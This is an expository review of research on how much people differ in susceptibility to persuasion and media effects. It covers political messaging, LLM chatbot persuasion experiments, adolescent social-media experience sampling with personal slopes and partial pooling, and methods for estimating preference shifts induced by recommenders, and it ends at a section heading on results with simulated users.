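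A second limit, which Hou and Fernández-Loría note, is that a model can at best predict the conditional average effect, meaning the average among people with the same measured characteristics. Suppose two 16-year-old girls have identical profiles, and a month of a video feed would raise one girl's interest in dieting by 20 points and leave the other's unchanged. A perfect model would predict 10 points for both. More participants would make that estimate more precise but would not show which girl the feed affects. To find out, researchers would need to measure something on which the girls differ, or observe each of them repeatedly with and without the feed.

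## Do people differ much in how political messages move them?

Searching for susceptible people is worthwhile only if some people are much more susceptible than others. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues that people differ little in their susceptibility to political arguments. When Americans read an argument for a policy, he writes, Republicans and Democrats, young and old, and more and less educated people all move slightly towards it, by about the same amount. Groups that disagreed beforehand still disagree about as much afterwards, so their opinions follow parallel lines on a graph.

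### Parallel persuasion

Coppock distinguishes a strong and a weak version of this claim. The strong version is that an argument has exactly the same effect on everyone. He concedes that this is easy to refute, because a large enough experiment could detect the difference between a 3-point effect on Democrats and a 5-point effect on Republicans. But he thinks such differences rarely matter politically. The weak version is that no argument moves one group towards its conclusion and pushes another away, an effect called *backlash*. Other researchers have reported backlash, but he found none in his own experiments.

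His evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers randomly choose some people to read an article or watch a video about a policy, then ask everyone for their views on it. The typical effect is about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The book's opening example uses a 1,000-word newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. The participants were 860 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 518 policy professionals such as political staff, journalists and lawyers. They rated their support for the tax from 1 to 7. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

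| Sample | Effect on Republicans | Effect on Democrats | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 1.13 | 0.54 | 0.59 (0.10 to 1.08) |
| Policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.23 (−0.40 to 0.86) |

Both parties moved in the same direction, which supports the weak version. But the effect was about twice as large for Republicans as for Democrats, and in the Mechanical Turk sample the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten days later, 80% of the effect remained among Republicans in that sample and 58% among Democrats, or about 0.9 points and 0.3 points, so the gap had widened in relative terms.

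In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), five political scientists discuss the book, and John Sides asks whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as much as the other. He acknowledges the point made in the book that equal changes in underlying opinion can look unequal on a survey scale. That is true, but the same distortion could also make unequal changes look equal.

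Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) provide stronger evidence that supporters of different parties respond alike. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, they tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect was similar for people with different party loyalties.

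Effects this small make it hard to tell whether one party is more responsive. If half the participants belonged to each party and half of each party saw an advertisement, the standard error of the difference in effects would be 4/√34,000, or about 0.02 standard deviations. The experiments would then reliably detect only differences of 0.06 standard deviations or more. On a scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is 0.09 points, nearly twice the average effect. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would improve the precision, but one party could still be twice as responsive as the other without the researchers noticing. The experiments do make it unlikely that a single advertisement moves either party very far.

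The claim also covers only facts and arguments. Coppock excludes *group cues*, or messages about which groups support a policy. When people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, support usually rises among Republicans and falls among Democrats. Another critic, Eunji Kim, objects that most persuasive messages now contain such cues. If she is right, the claim leaves out much of the political communication people see, including the kind most likely to move groups in opposite directions.

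### Tailoring messages to their readers

If people respond alike, a campaign should gain little by sending different messages to different people, a practice called *microtargeting*. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested this by using machine learning to predict which advertisement would work best for whom. They found some benefit from targeting people by one attribute, but MIT News reports that combining several, such as ideology, age and moral values, added no further benefit. The benefit varied considerably between the two main policies they studied.

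The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes two further results from the same paper. Targeting different issues to different people was no more effective than sending everyone a single advertisement that had done well in tests. But microtargeting clearly outperformed a campaign that sent out advertisements without testing or targeting them. Much of microtargeting's advantage over such a campaign may therefore come from finding a good advertisement.

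Large language models make it practical to write a separate message for every reader. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* gives the example of a 28-year-old liberal, nonreligious woman with a college degree and a 61-year-old conservative, religious man who only finished high school, who could receive very different messages. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested tailored messages written by GPT-4 in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). The tailored messages raised support for a position by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.226). The pattern held when GPT-4 used different numbers and types of attributes to tailor the messages.

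A p-value of 0.226 for a difference of 1.37 points implies a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 95% interval for the benefit of tailoring is about −3.6 to +0.8 points. A benefit of even one point is therefore unlikely for messages of this kind.

Simchon and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. In two of their four studies, political advertisements matched to people's personalities were more effective than unmatched ones. But this means that participants judged the matched advertisements to be more persuasive, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues. People can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds, so these judgments are weaker evidence than a change in opinion.

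### When a difference is worth acting on

People can differ in susceptibility even when tailoring messages to them does not help. If every advertisement moves one voter by 20 points and no advertisement moves a second voter, the two differ greatly in susceptibility, but showing them different advertisements would work no better than showing them the same one. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, show that personalisation helps only when the best message for some people is not the best message for others.

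They illustrate this with a company that can send its customers text message A or text message B. In one invented experiment, customers spend 24.5 on average after A and 26.5 after B. B's advantage shrinks as income rises, and above a certain income A works better. Sending each customer the better message raises average spending to 26.9. In a second experiment, B's advantage shrinks with income at the same rate, but the averages are 19.5 and 31.5. Almost no customer is rich enough for A to be better, so the company should send B to everyone. The effects vary equally in both experiments, but the variation affects what the company should do only in the first.

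For two messages whose outcomes follow normal distributions with equal spread, Shchetkina and Berman derive the gain from choosing the better message for each person instead of sending everyone the one that is better on average:

gain = s·φ(d/s) − d·(1 − Φ(d/s)), where s = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

Here d is the difference between the two messages' average outcomes, σ is the standard deviation of people's outcomes under each message, and ρ is the correlation between a person's outcomes under the two messages. φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The quantity s measures how much one message's advantage over the other varies between people.

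The formula also works with effects in place of outcomes, because subtracting one outcome from the other cancels out a person's starting opinion. Suppose two political advertisements have average effects of 5 and 4 points, and the effect of each varies between people with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Correlation between a person's responses to the two advertisements | Gain from choosing the better one for each person |
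|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 points |
| 0.9 | 0.3 points |
| 0.99 | 0.01 points |

Susceptibility varies by the same amount in every row. Tailoring stops working as the correlation rises because the two advertisements increasingly move the same people most. The results of Hackenburg and Margetts are therefore compatible with a small group of people being easily moved by almost anything.

These gains assume that the campaign knows how each person would respond, but in practice it has to predict this from recorded traits. Shchetkina and Berman examined two large trials of text messages encouraging flu vaccination. In a trial of 22 messages with 689,693 people at Walmart, personalisation improved on the best single message by 4%. In a trial of 19 messages with 74,811 patients of two health systems, the improvement was 18%. They attribute most of the difference to larger predictable variation in the second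 trial, which recorded more relevant traits, including past flu vaccination.

Whether the best choice differs between people depends on the options available, which matters when the goal is to protect users instead of persuading them. A campaign chooses between messages, but a platform can also choose not to show something at all. If a feed makes 98% of users slightly better off and 2% much worse off, the best choice is to show it to the 98% and withhold it from the 2%. Withholding it would help the 2% even if no tailored version would, but the platform would have to identify them.

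### Conversations with chatbots

Unlike a prewritten message, a chatbot can also respond to what a person says. Noels and colleagues report that Salvi and colleagues (2025) found GPT-4 about as persuasive as a human opponent in live debates, and significantly more persuasive than humans when it had a little personal information about the person it was debating. This suggests that tailoring may work better in conversation than in a single message. But both results compare GPT-4 with people. To show that the personal information made the difference, a study would have to directly compare GPT-4 with and without it.

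*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants that measured how far chatbots moved people. In the first, in August 2025, some participants talked with one of four chatbots that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Others watched either a 30- to 60-second campaign video making the same case or a video unrelated to politics. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20 percentage points, and the campaign video raised it by 13.5. In conversations about the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for a campaign video, based on an earlier study.

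The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants. The chatbots argued against each person's existing view on one of the same two issues, and the results differed by the direction of the argument.

| Model | Effect on people who opposed the policy | Effect on people who supported the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 points | 12 points |
| GPT-5 | 21 points | 12 points |
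| Gemini 3 | 21 points | 10 points |
| Grok 4 | 17 points | 8 points |

People who began with the more conservative view moved by about 21 points on average across the four models, while those who began with the more liberal view moved by about 10. Chen and colleagues caution that this does not prove that conservatives are more susceptible. The models may argue better for liberal positions, the conservatives who join survey panels may be unusually open to persuasion, or the pattern may be specific to these two issues.

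The ratio of about two to one is similar to that in the flat-tax experiment, but the gap between the groups here is 11 percentage points, twice the whole effect that Coppock regards as typical. If a persuader becomes more effective and the ratio between groups stays the same, the gap grows in proportion. A difference that had little practical importance for a newspaper article may therefore matter for a chatbot.

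The instructions given to a model made nearly as much difference as the direction of the argument. In earlier experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that telling a model to rely on information increased its effect by 2.26 points compared with simply telling it to persuade. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the same approach raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 to 20 points but lowered that of GPT-5 from 20 to 11. A person's measured susceptibility can therefore depend heavily on the model doing the persuading and the instructions it was given.

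### People who choose what they read and watch

In most of these experiments, researchers decided what people saw. People usually choose what to read or watch, and those who choose a message may respond differently from those who would avoid it. Jun and Lee (2019), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, study this with the *persuasion rate*. Among people who would not do what the persuader wants without the message, this is the share who would do it if exposed to the message.

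Jun and Lee reanalysed an experiment by Gerber, Karlan and Bergan, who gave randomly chosen people a free subscription to *The Washington Post*. In a follow-up survey, 35% of the people with a subscription and 30% of the others said they had voted for the Democratic candidate for governor. If reading a newspaper turned nobody against the Democrat, as Jun and Lee assume, then between 7% and 63% of the people who would not otherwise have voted Democratic would do so if they read a newspaper regularly. The estimate was 81% among the *compliers*, the people who read one regularly only because of the free subscription. Because 81% is above the upper limit for the whole population, Jun and Lee conclude that people differ greatly in how easily they are persuaded.

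The data support this conclusion only weakly. The survey included 701 people, and 56% of those with a subscription read a newspaper several times a week, compared with 50% of the others. The compliers were therefore about 6% of the sample, or roughly 18 of the 286 people who received the subscription. The 80% confidence interval for their persuasion rate runs from 12% to 100%, which overlaps most of the range for the population. The method also assumes the subscription did not affect people who already read another newspaper. If the *Post* changed some of their votes, the calculation attributes those changes to the compliers and overstates how easily they were persuaded.

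A second reanalysis, of the 1999 Russian parliamentary election, provides better evidence of variation. The television channel NTV opposed the pro-government party Unity, and the strength of its signal varied from place to place. Jun and Lee used this variation to estimate persuasion rates for people with different inclinations to watch. Among people strongly inclined to watch, NTV persuaded about 90% of those who would otherwise have voted for Unity not to. Among people with little inclination to watch, it persuaded 54%. For votes in favour of OVR, an opposition party that NTV supported, the people most inclined to watch were instead the least affected. The exact rates depend on the statistical model, but the results suggest that an experiment that assigns the same video to everyone can misjudge its effect on the people who would actually watch it.

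### Who and what the experiments left out

Mechanical Turk and Prolific, the survey platform that Chen and colleagues used, accept only adults, so results from their members provide no direct evidence about minors. The flat-tax and chatbot experiments also were not designed to recruit people in crisis. A child who confides in a chatbot, or an adult who uses one during a psychotic episode, might respond quite differently from a paid survey participant considering tax policy.

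The exposures were also short. Participants in the second chatbot experiment typically wrote 68 words and received 757 over seven turns, then immediately answered questions about the policy. Coppock finds that between a third and a half of an average effect remains after ten days. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in three countries in which the effects of short chatbot conversations partly lasted for more than a month. But the effect of daily conversations can't be inferred from the lasting effect of one, because small differences in susceptibility can build up with repetition.

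Nearly all the political outcomes were survey answers. Participants could agree with a chatbot about the minimum wage without voting differently, and an opinion on a policy differs from a preference about how to live. The effect of a system on how much people want to see their friends may vary more, or less, from person to person than the effect of a political message on their opinions.

Similar group averages also provide little information about individuals. When chatbots raise support for a policy by 20 points, at least one person in five supports it who otherwise would not have. If nobody moved the other way, the remaining four in five gave the same yes-or-no answer they would have given anyway. The people who switched may have been especially susceptible, or they may already have been close to supporting the policy.

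A highly susceptible minority could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose 2% of the Republicans in the flat-tax experiment had moved 3 points more than the rest, on a scale where the largest possible change is 6. The average effect on Republicans would have risen by only 0.06 points, less than a third of its standard error. Knowing whom to look for would not have helped much in such a small sample. Even in the second chatbot experiment, 2% of participants would have been only about 123 people. If half of them had talked with a chatbot, the researchers could have reliably detected a difference only if the conversations had moved this group about 25 percentage points more than everyone else.

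## Social media and adolescents, estimated one person at a time

The survey experiments on political messages included only adults and questioned each of them a few times at most. Researchers who study teenagers' moods often use *experience sampling*, in which participants answer short surveys on their phones several times a day. With dozens of answers from one girl, they can estimate an effect for her alone by comparing how happy she is after using social media with how happy she is at other times.

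These studies measure feelings, not preferences. But person-by-person estimates work best for effects that wear off quickly, so they suit happiness, which rises and falls within hours.

### A week of readings from 63 pupils

For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) recruited 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 from a secondary school in the south of the Netherlands. An app prompted them six times a day for a week, and they completed 2,155 surveys, about 34 each. Each survey asked how happy they felt at that moment, from 1 to 7, and how many minutes of the past hour they had spent on their three favourite platforms. The researchers separated active use, such as sending messages, from passive use, such as reading messages and looking at other people's posts.

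On average, the pupils were 0.14 points happier after some passive use than after none, with a standard error of 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Beyens and colleagues then estimated the association for each pupil and reported that 44% felt neither better nor worse after passive use, 46% felt better and 10% felt worse. These percentages fit 27, 28 and 6 pupils out of 61, so probably six pupils felt worse.

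The evidence that pupils differed depended on how the researchers measured use. They fitted six models, measuring use either as yes-or-no or in minutes for all platforms together, Instagram alone and WhatsApp alone. Differences between pupils were significant in only two. One was the model behind the 44/46/10 split. The other used minutes spent looking at Instagram, where 74% of pupils showed little or no association, 17% felt better after longer use and 9% felt worse.

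### A personal slope

A fuller version of the model, which the same research group used later, predicts an adolescent's happiness at each reading from three things:

y_it = μ_i + φ_i·(y_i,t−1 − μ_i) + β_i·(u_it − ū_i) + e_it

Here y_it is the happiness of person i at reading t, and μ_i is that person's usual level, or *baseline*. The *carry-over* φ_i is the share of an unusually good or bad mood that remains from the previous reading. Variable u_it is the person's social media use in the past hour, ū_i is their average use, and β_i is their *personal slope*, the change in happiness that goes with using social media more than usual. The error e_it includes everything else.

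Suppose a girl's baseline is 5, her last reading was 4 and her carry-over is 0.3. She has used social media for 20 minutes more than usual, and her slope is −0.1 per ten minutes. The model predicts 5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 4.5. Without the carry-over, researchers could mistake what remains of an earlier bad mood for an effect of social media.

In their 2020 analysis, Beyens and colleagues allowed for a steady drift in happiness over the week but did not include a carry-over. In *Changing or stable?* (2024), Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues added the carry-over and rescaled the time between readings to steps of two hours.

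Researchers usually report standardised slopes. A slope of −0.10 means that when use rises by one of the person's own standard deviations, happiness is a tenth of a standard deviation lower. In the model, personal slopes follow a bell-shaped distribution around the group average, with standard deviation τ. If the slopes measured causal effects, τ would measure how much susceptibility varies from person to person.

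### Partial pooling

With 34 readings, the standard error of one person's standardised slope is about 1/√34, or 0.17. A pupil whose true slope was zero could easily appear to have a slope of −0.2 or +0.2. *Partial pooling* reduces this error by combining each person's own slope with the group average:

pooled slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × group average, where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

If people truly differ a lot, or each person's slope is estimated precisely, w is close to 1 and the model relies mostly on the person's own data. If the true differences are small or the data are noisy, w is close to 0. In *Dynamics of adolescents’ smartphone use and well-being are positive but ephemeral*, Marciano, Driver and colleagues (2022) place this approach between giving everyone the same slope and analysing each person separately.

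For τ = 0.10, the weight grows slowly with the number of readings.

| Readings per person | Standard error of own slope | Weight on own data |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 97 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average but less accurate for unusual people. Suppose a boy's true slope is −0.40 and the group average is 0.06. With 34 readings, his pooled slope would average 0.25 × (−0.40) + 0.75 × 0.06, or about −0.06. Researchers who counted slopes between −0.10 and 0.10 as no effect would probably miss him, although he is among the people they most want to find.

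### How much of the 44/46/10 split could be chance?

Beyens and colleagues classed pupils as unaffected if their slopes fell between −0.10 and 0.10. Suppose every pupil had the same true slope of 0.06, the average they reported for passive use. If the researchers had estimated each slope separately, with a standard error of 0.17, sampling error alone would have put about 42% of pupils in the unaffected group, 41% in the group that felt better and 17% in the group that felt worse, which is close to the published split.

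But Beyens and colleagues took their slopes from a model that had already pooled them. If that model had correctly detected no differences between pupils, w would have been zero, every pupil's pooled slope would have been 0.06, and all of them would have counted as unaffected. Chance could therefore explain the whole split only if it had also caused the model to overestimate τ.

The estimated variance of the slopes was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.05. This corresponds to a τ of about 0.33 happiness points, with a rough 95% range from 0.11 to 0.46. The pupils' slopes probably differed, but by an uncertain amount. The Akaike criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its complexity, favoured including the personal slopes. The Bayesian criterion, which penalises complexity more heavily, narrowly favoured leaving them out.

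Even if the differences were real, the labels on individual pupils were unreliable. In standardised units, a τ of 0.33 points is about 0.15, which gives a weight of about 0.42. Four of the six pupils who felt worse had slopes between −0.20 and −0.10. For a pupil with a slope of −0.15, the 95% interval would run from about −0.37 to 0.07, with a one-in-three chance that the true slope was above −0.10.

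### The critics' objections

Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025), in *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, reanalysed the same data to see how many pupils they could classify with confidence. They treated any association smaller than 0.14 happiness points as negligible, because people would hardly notice such a change. Only one of the 63 pupils had a 95% interval entirely outside that range, and that pupil felt better after passive use. The results for the other 62 were inconclusive, so they do not show that those pupils were unaffected.

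Their other statistical objection is to using pooled slopes to describe a population. Pooling pulls the slopes together, so they vary less than the true slopes. In the reanalysis, the pooled slopes had a standard deviation of 0.27 points, while the model's estimate of τ was 0.42. Vuorre and colleagues therefore calculated the shares from the estimated average and τ. They put 23% of the population in the negative group, 24% in the negligible group and 53% in the positive group. The interval for the negative group runs from 8% to 39%.

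Much of the difference from the original split comes from the new cut-off. A change of 0.14 points is only about 0.06 in standardised units, so fewer people fall within the negligible range. With the original cut-off of 0.10, the same average and τ would give about 17% negative, 38% unaffected and 45% positive. Correcting for pooling therefore raises the negative group from 10% to about 17%, even though the critics are sceptical of the original claims.

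Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media*, object that people differ in almost every psychological process, so finding some variation is unsurprising. They want researchers to report the size of the variation and decide beforehand how much would matter. They suggest a *heterogeneity interval*, which covers the middle 95% of personal slopes in the population. For passive Instagram use, the slopes averaged 0.06 points with a standard deviation of 0.24, so the interval runs from −0.41 to 0.53.

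Johannes and colleagues count a slope as important only if it is at least one happiness point, which would apply to about 7 people in 100,000. (Their article prints this as 0.00007%, but the correct percentage is 0.007%.) The variation looks trivial only because the slope covers a short period of use. Johannes and colleagues describe that period as five minutes, but Beyens and colleagues scaled use in units of ten. If the association is linear, a slope of −0.33 per ten minutes adds up to a full point over half an hour, and about 5% of the population would have a slope at least that negative. This figure is also uncertain, because the evidence that Instagram slopes vary at all is weak (p = 0.068).

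### A larger sample

In *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects* (2024), Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers reply that their later studies collected far more data. In one study, 387 adolescents each received 126 prompts over three weeks. The average association between browsing social media and well-being was zero, but individual adolescents' slopes ranged from −0.30 to 0.35. About 20% of participants had a negative slope, 60% had a slope near zero and 20% had a positive slope.

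This study used cut-offs of −0.05 and 0.05, so its percentages cannot be compared with the 44/46/10 split. The lower cut-off also includes very small changes. Given the spread of readings that Pouwels and colleagues report from the same project, a slope of −0.05 means that an adolescent is about 0.06 points less happy, on a seven-point scale, after using social media for 15 minutes more than usual.

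Valkenburg and colleagues also found that 5% of participants had a significantly negative slope and 3% a significantly positive one. If each person were tested separately and none had any association, about 2.5% would still show a significantly negative slope by chance, and another 2.5% a significantly positive one. Pooling data across participants makes such false positives rarer, so a few adolescents probably do feel worse after browsing, but far fewer than 20% can be identified.

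The results differed for distraction. Social media use was associated with more distraction in 76% of adolescents, and the slope was significantly positive for 38%. The average slope was substantial, at 0.18. When the average is substantial and most people share its direction, estimating each person's slope adds less information than when the average is near zero.

Valkenburg and colleagues also looked for a characteristic that might identify the adolescents with negative slopes. Among adolescents who felt envy while browsing, 25% had a negative slope, compared with 13% of those who did not. A negative slope was therefore about twice as common among the envious adolescents, but using envy to predict one would be wrong for three in four of them.

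### Does susceptibility last?

Identifying susceptible adolescents is of limited use if different ones are susceptible six months later. Pouwels and colleagues tested whether the same adolescents stay susceptible, using 297 participants from the project who were aged 13 to 16 at the start. They took part in two three-week periods of experience sampling, one beginning in November 2019 and the other in June 2020, just after the first COVID-19 lockdown. They completed an average of 97 surveys in the first period and 73 in the second.

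The researchers estimated each adolescent's slope in both periods and correlated the two sets. The correlation was only 0.11 for happiness (p = 0.055). It was 0.25 for self-esteem and 0.05 for how close the adolescents felt to their friends. By contrast, each adolescent's average happiness in one period correlated at 0.73 with their average in the other.

These correlations may be low because susceptibility changed, or because it was stable but measured too noisily for the same people to stand out both times. The high correlation for average happiness does not settle which explanation is right. An average of 97 readings has a small error compared with the large differences between people, but a slope estimated from the same readings has an error about as large as the true differences between people's slopes.

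A rough calculation shows how much of the instability could be due to noise. The weight w from partial pooling is also the reliability of a slope, the share of the variation in separately estimated slopes that reflects true differences. If true slopes never changed, the estimates from the two periods would correlate at about √(w₁ × w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the reliabilities in each period. For happiness, the published spread of the pooled slopes implies a τ of about 0.10 and reliabilities of 0.49 and 0.40, so the estimates would correlate at only about 0.44 even if susceptibility were perfectly stable. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.44 gives an estimate of the correlation between the true slopes.

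| Outcome | Observed correlation | Expected if susceptibility never changed | Implied correlation of true slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Self-esteem | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Closeness to friends | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.08 |

Noise therefore explains part of the instability but probably not all of it. For happiness, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about 0 to 0.5, so moderate stability is possible and perfect stability is unlikely. The calculation assumes that the readings are independent and the reported minutes are accurate. If the data are noisier than this assumes, susceptibility was more stable than the table suggests. Pouwels and colleagues also warn that measurement error may have lowered their correlations.

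The average effect on closeness to friends also changed, from −0.02 in the first period to 0.09 in the second. Sampling error in an average over 297 people is too small to explain this shift. The lockdown may have made online contact more valuable, but the researchers had also changed the questionnaire. In the first period they asked about eight kinds of use and added up the minutes, and in the second they asked the adolescents to add up the minutes themselves. Either change could also have altered individual slopes.

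Pouwels and colleagues also sorted the adolescents into negative, negligible and positive groups in each period, again with cut-offs of −0.05 and 0.05. For happiness, 49% stayed in the same group. The researchers suggest from results like this that stable factors may account for about half of the variation in effects, but this does not follow, because many people would stay in the same group by chance. If the slopes for happiness followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, about 28% of adolescents were in the negative group in the first period and 12% in the second. Chance alone would then put 3% in the negative group both times, and the researchers found 3%. For self-esteem, chance would produce about 6%, and they found 9%. The evidence for a group that is persistently worse off is therefore weak for self-esteem and absent for happiness.

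Adolescents with low self-esteem in the first period tended to have more positive slopes for self-esteem in the second, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier slopes. Pouwels and colleagues suggest that online contact may be easier for young people who find meeting in person stressful. Using low self-esteem to identify adolescents harmed by social media would therefore have picked out the wrong people in this sample.

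A longer recording period would reduce the noise, but the adolescent's susceptibility could change during it. If it does, the estimate averages several different slopes and may not describe the person at any particular time. Detecting a personal slope of 0.10 with 80% power takes about 784 readings (2.8² / 0.10²), or more than four months at six a day, even if the adolescent never misses a survey. A larger slope, such as −0.30, takes only about 87 readings, which most participants in a three-week study can provide.

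Researchers could separate noise from change by estimating each adolescent's slope twice within the same three weeks, once from the odd days and once from the even days. If the two estimates agreed well but neither predicted the slope six months later, susceptibility would have changed. If they agreed no better than estimates made six months apart, noise alone could explain the result.

### Sensitive ages

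The Dutch studies cover too narrow an age range to show whether susceptibility rises and falls during adolescence. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, using yearly surveys of 17,409 people in the United Kingdom aged 10 to 21. They tested whether people who used social media more than usual for them in one year were less satisfied with their lives a year later.

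They found such a link among girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19. The link may appear earlier in girls because they reach puberty earlier, and the link at 19 may arise because many people leave home or start work around then, but the researchers did not test these explanations. They looked for links at many ages in both sexes, so the exact age ranges are less certain than the general finding that the link varies with age.

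These associations are averages for people of the same age and sex, not estimates for each individual. The surveys also measured general life satisfaction a year later, while the Dutch studies measured feelings within the hour. An adolescent could enjoy every session and still become less satisfied over the year, for example because of lost sleep.

### Why a personal slope is not yet a causal effect

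Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as their family background or usual level of happiness, but not the influence of things that change from hour to hour, such as whether they are alone, bored or in school.

Suppose Instagram has no effect on the happiness of either Anna or Ben. Both average 5.5 when with friends and 4 when alone. Anna opens the app only when she is alone, so she is 1.5 points less happy when she uses it. Ben looks at it only with friends, so he is 1.5 points happier. A researcher would find strong slopes in opposite directions, although neither is susceptible. Vuorre and colleagues make the same objection in general terms when they say that slopes can differ because the confounding differs between people. The estimated τ would then partly measure how differently adolescents use their phones, and more readings would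 not fix this.

The order of events is also uncertain. Pouwels and colleagues argue that use comes before happiness in their data, because the survey asks about use in the past hour and current happiness. But a boy who felt lonely 50 minutes ago may have picked up his phone for that reason and still feel lonely now. Adjusting for carry-over removes only the part of his mood that was already present at the previous reading, which may have been hours earlier.

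Marciano and colleagues found evidence that mood can influence use. They followed 82 Swiss adolescents for 45 days, recording their phone use automatically and asking them each day how they felt. Higher well-being predicted longer phone use afterwards. More frequent use also predicted slightly higher well-being the next day, by about 0.04 standard deviations. For many adolescents, the links in both directions were close to zero. Automatic recording removes errors in recalling phone time, but where the adolescents were or whom they were with could still have influenced the results. Orben and colleagues also found that people whose life satisfaction had fallen used social media more a year later.

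Random assignment would solve both problems. Johannes and colleagues cite a few experiments in realistic conditions that found no average causal effect. To estimate the effect on one adolescent, an app could block social media on randomly chosen days. Even after 20 weeks of daily happiness ratings, with social media blocked on half the days, researchers could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more of that person's daily happiness.

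## Learning each user's preference changes from interaction records

The Dutch adolescents each answered about a hundred surveys in three weeks. A video platform can record thousands of choices by one user, together with everything it offered at the time. These records are long and easy to collect, but they contain only behaviour. Researchers have to infer the user's preferences from the choices to find out how those preferences changed, or would change under different recommendations.

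In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to learn each user's preference changes from interaction records before a company deploys a new recommender. They tested this early proposal only on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew because they had programmed them.

### From choices to preferences

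The method represents a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, u_t, and each item as a list of the same length, x. The item's value to the user is u_t·x, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. At each step the recommender offers a selection of items, or *slate*, and the user picks one. The user's hidden state then changes. This state includes their preferences and anything else that affects their later behaviour, such as what they expect the feed to show next.

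Carroll and colleagues assume that researchers know the *choice model*, the rule that connects preferences to choices:

P(choose x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β · u_t·x)

The number β measures how consistently users pick what they value most. If two items are equally common and a user values the first 0.5 more than the second, she picks the first 62% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 4.

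Estimates of preference change depend heavily on this assumption. If the woman's rate rises from 62% to 88%, her preferences may have shifted, with the gap between the two values growing from 0.5 to 2, or they may be the same as before and she may have started choosing more carefully. Her choices fit both explanations.

When Carroll and colleagues gave their method a moderately wrong choice model, it still predicted preferences nearly as well as a benchmark that knew the true preference dynamics. Larger errors in the choice model made the method worse at predicting both preferences and choices, and researchers could notice the worse choice predictions in real data. But Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can imply exactly the same choices, so a model can predict choices as well as possible and still be wrong about what users want.

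### Simulating a new recommender

Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on past slates and choices:

1. The network reads a user's slates and choices up to step t and outputs a probability distribution over their preferences at step t + 1.
2. The choice model combines this distribution with the next slate to give each item a probability.
3. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the item the user actually chose.

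Over many users, the network learns the preference dynamics without anyone writing down the update rule. Researchers can then forecast what a new recommender would do to a particular user:

1. Start with the user's real history.
2. Let the new recommender pick the next slate.
3. Draw a choice at random from the network's predicted probabilities.
4. Add the slate and the choice to the history as if they had happened, and repeat up to the date of interest.
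5. Simulate many such futures, and average the network's beliefs about the user's preferences at each step.

This procedure starts from the user's current preferences, so it misses any shift an earlier recommender already caused. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second version, which estimates the user's initial preferences from their later choices and then simulates how those preferences would have developed if a different recommender had been used from the start. In the researchers' tests, these counterfactual estimates for individual users were generally somewhat less accurate than the forecasts.

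### The comparison with "natural" shifts

People's tastes change whatever a recommender shows them, so a predicted shift has to be compared with a baseline. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is the preferences a person would develop if they could see all the available content and choose freely. As a practical substitute, they use the preferences the person would develop with a recommender that picks items at random, and they call the changes that occur with it *natural preference shifts*.

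They then give the items the user chose under the new recommender three scores, based on the user's preferences at the time, initial preferences, and natural preferences. If a recommender turns a man who liked cooking videos into one who likes gambling videos, his choices score well by his current preferences and badly by his initial ones. The sum of the three scores is their rough measure of how well the recommender serves the user.

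A random feed is a questionable baseline because it also influences users. In the simulation, it moved most of them towards one particular set of preferences. A person without a recommender would probably not watch random videos, and might instead ask a friend what to watch or go for a walk. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of one feed relative to another, which may differ from the effect of having a feed at all.

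### Results with simulated users

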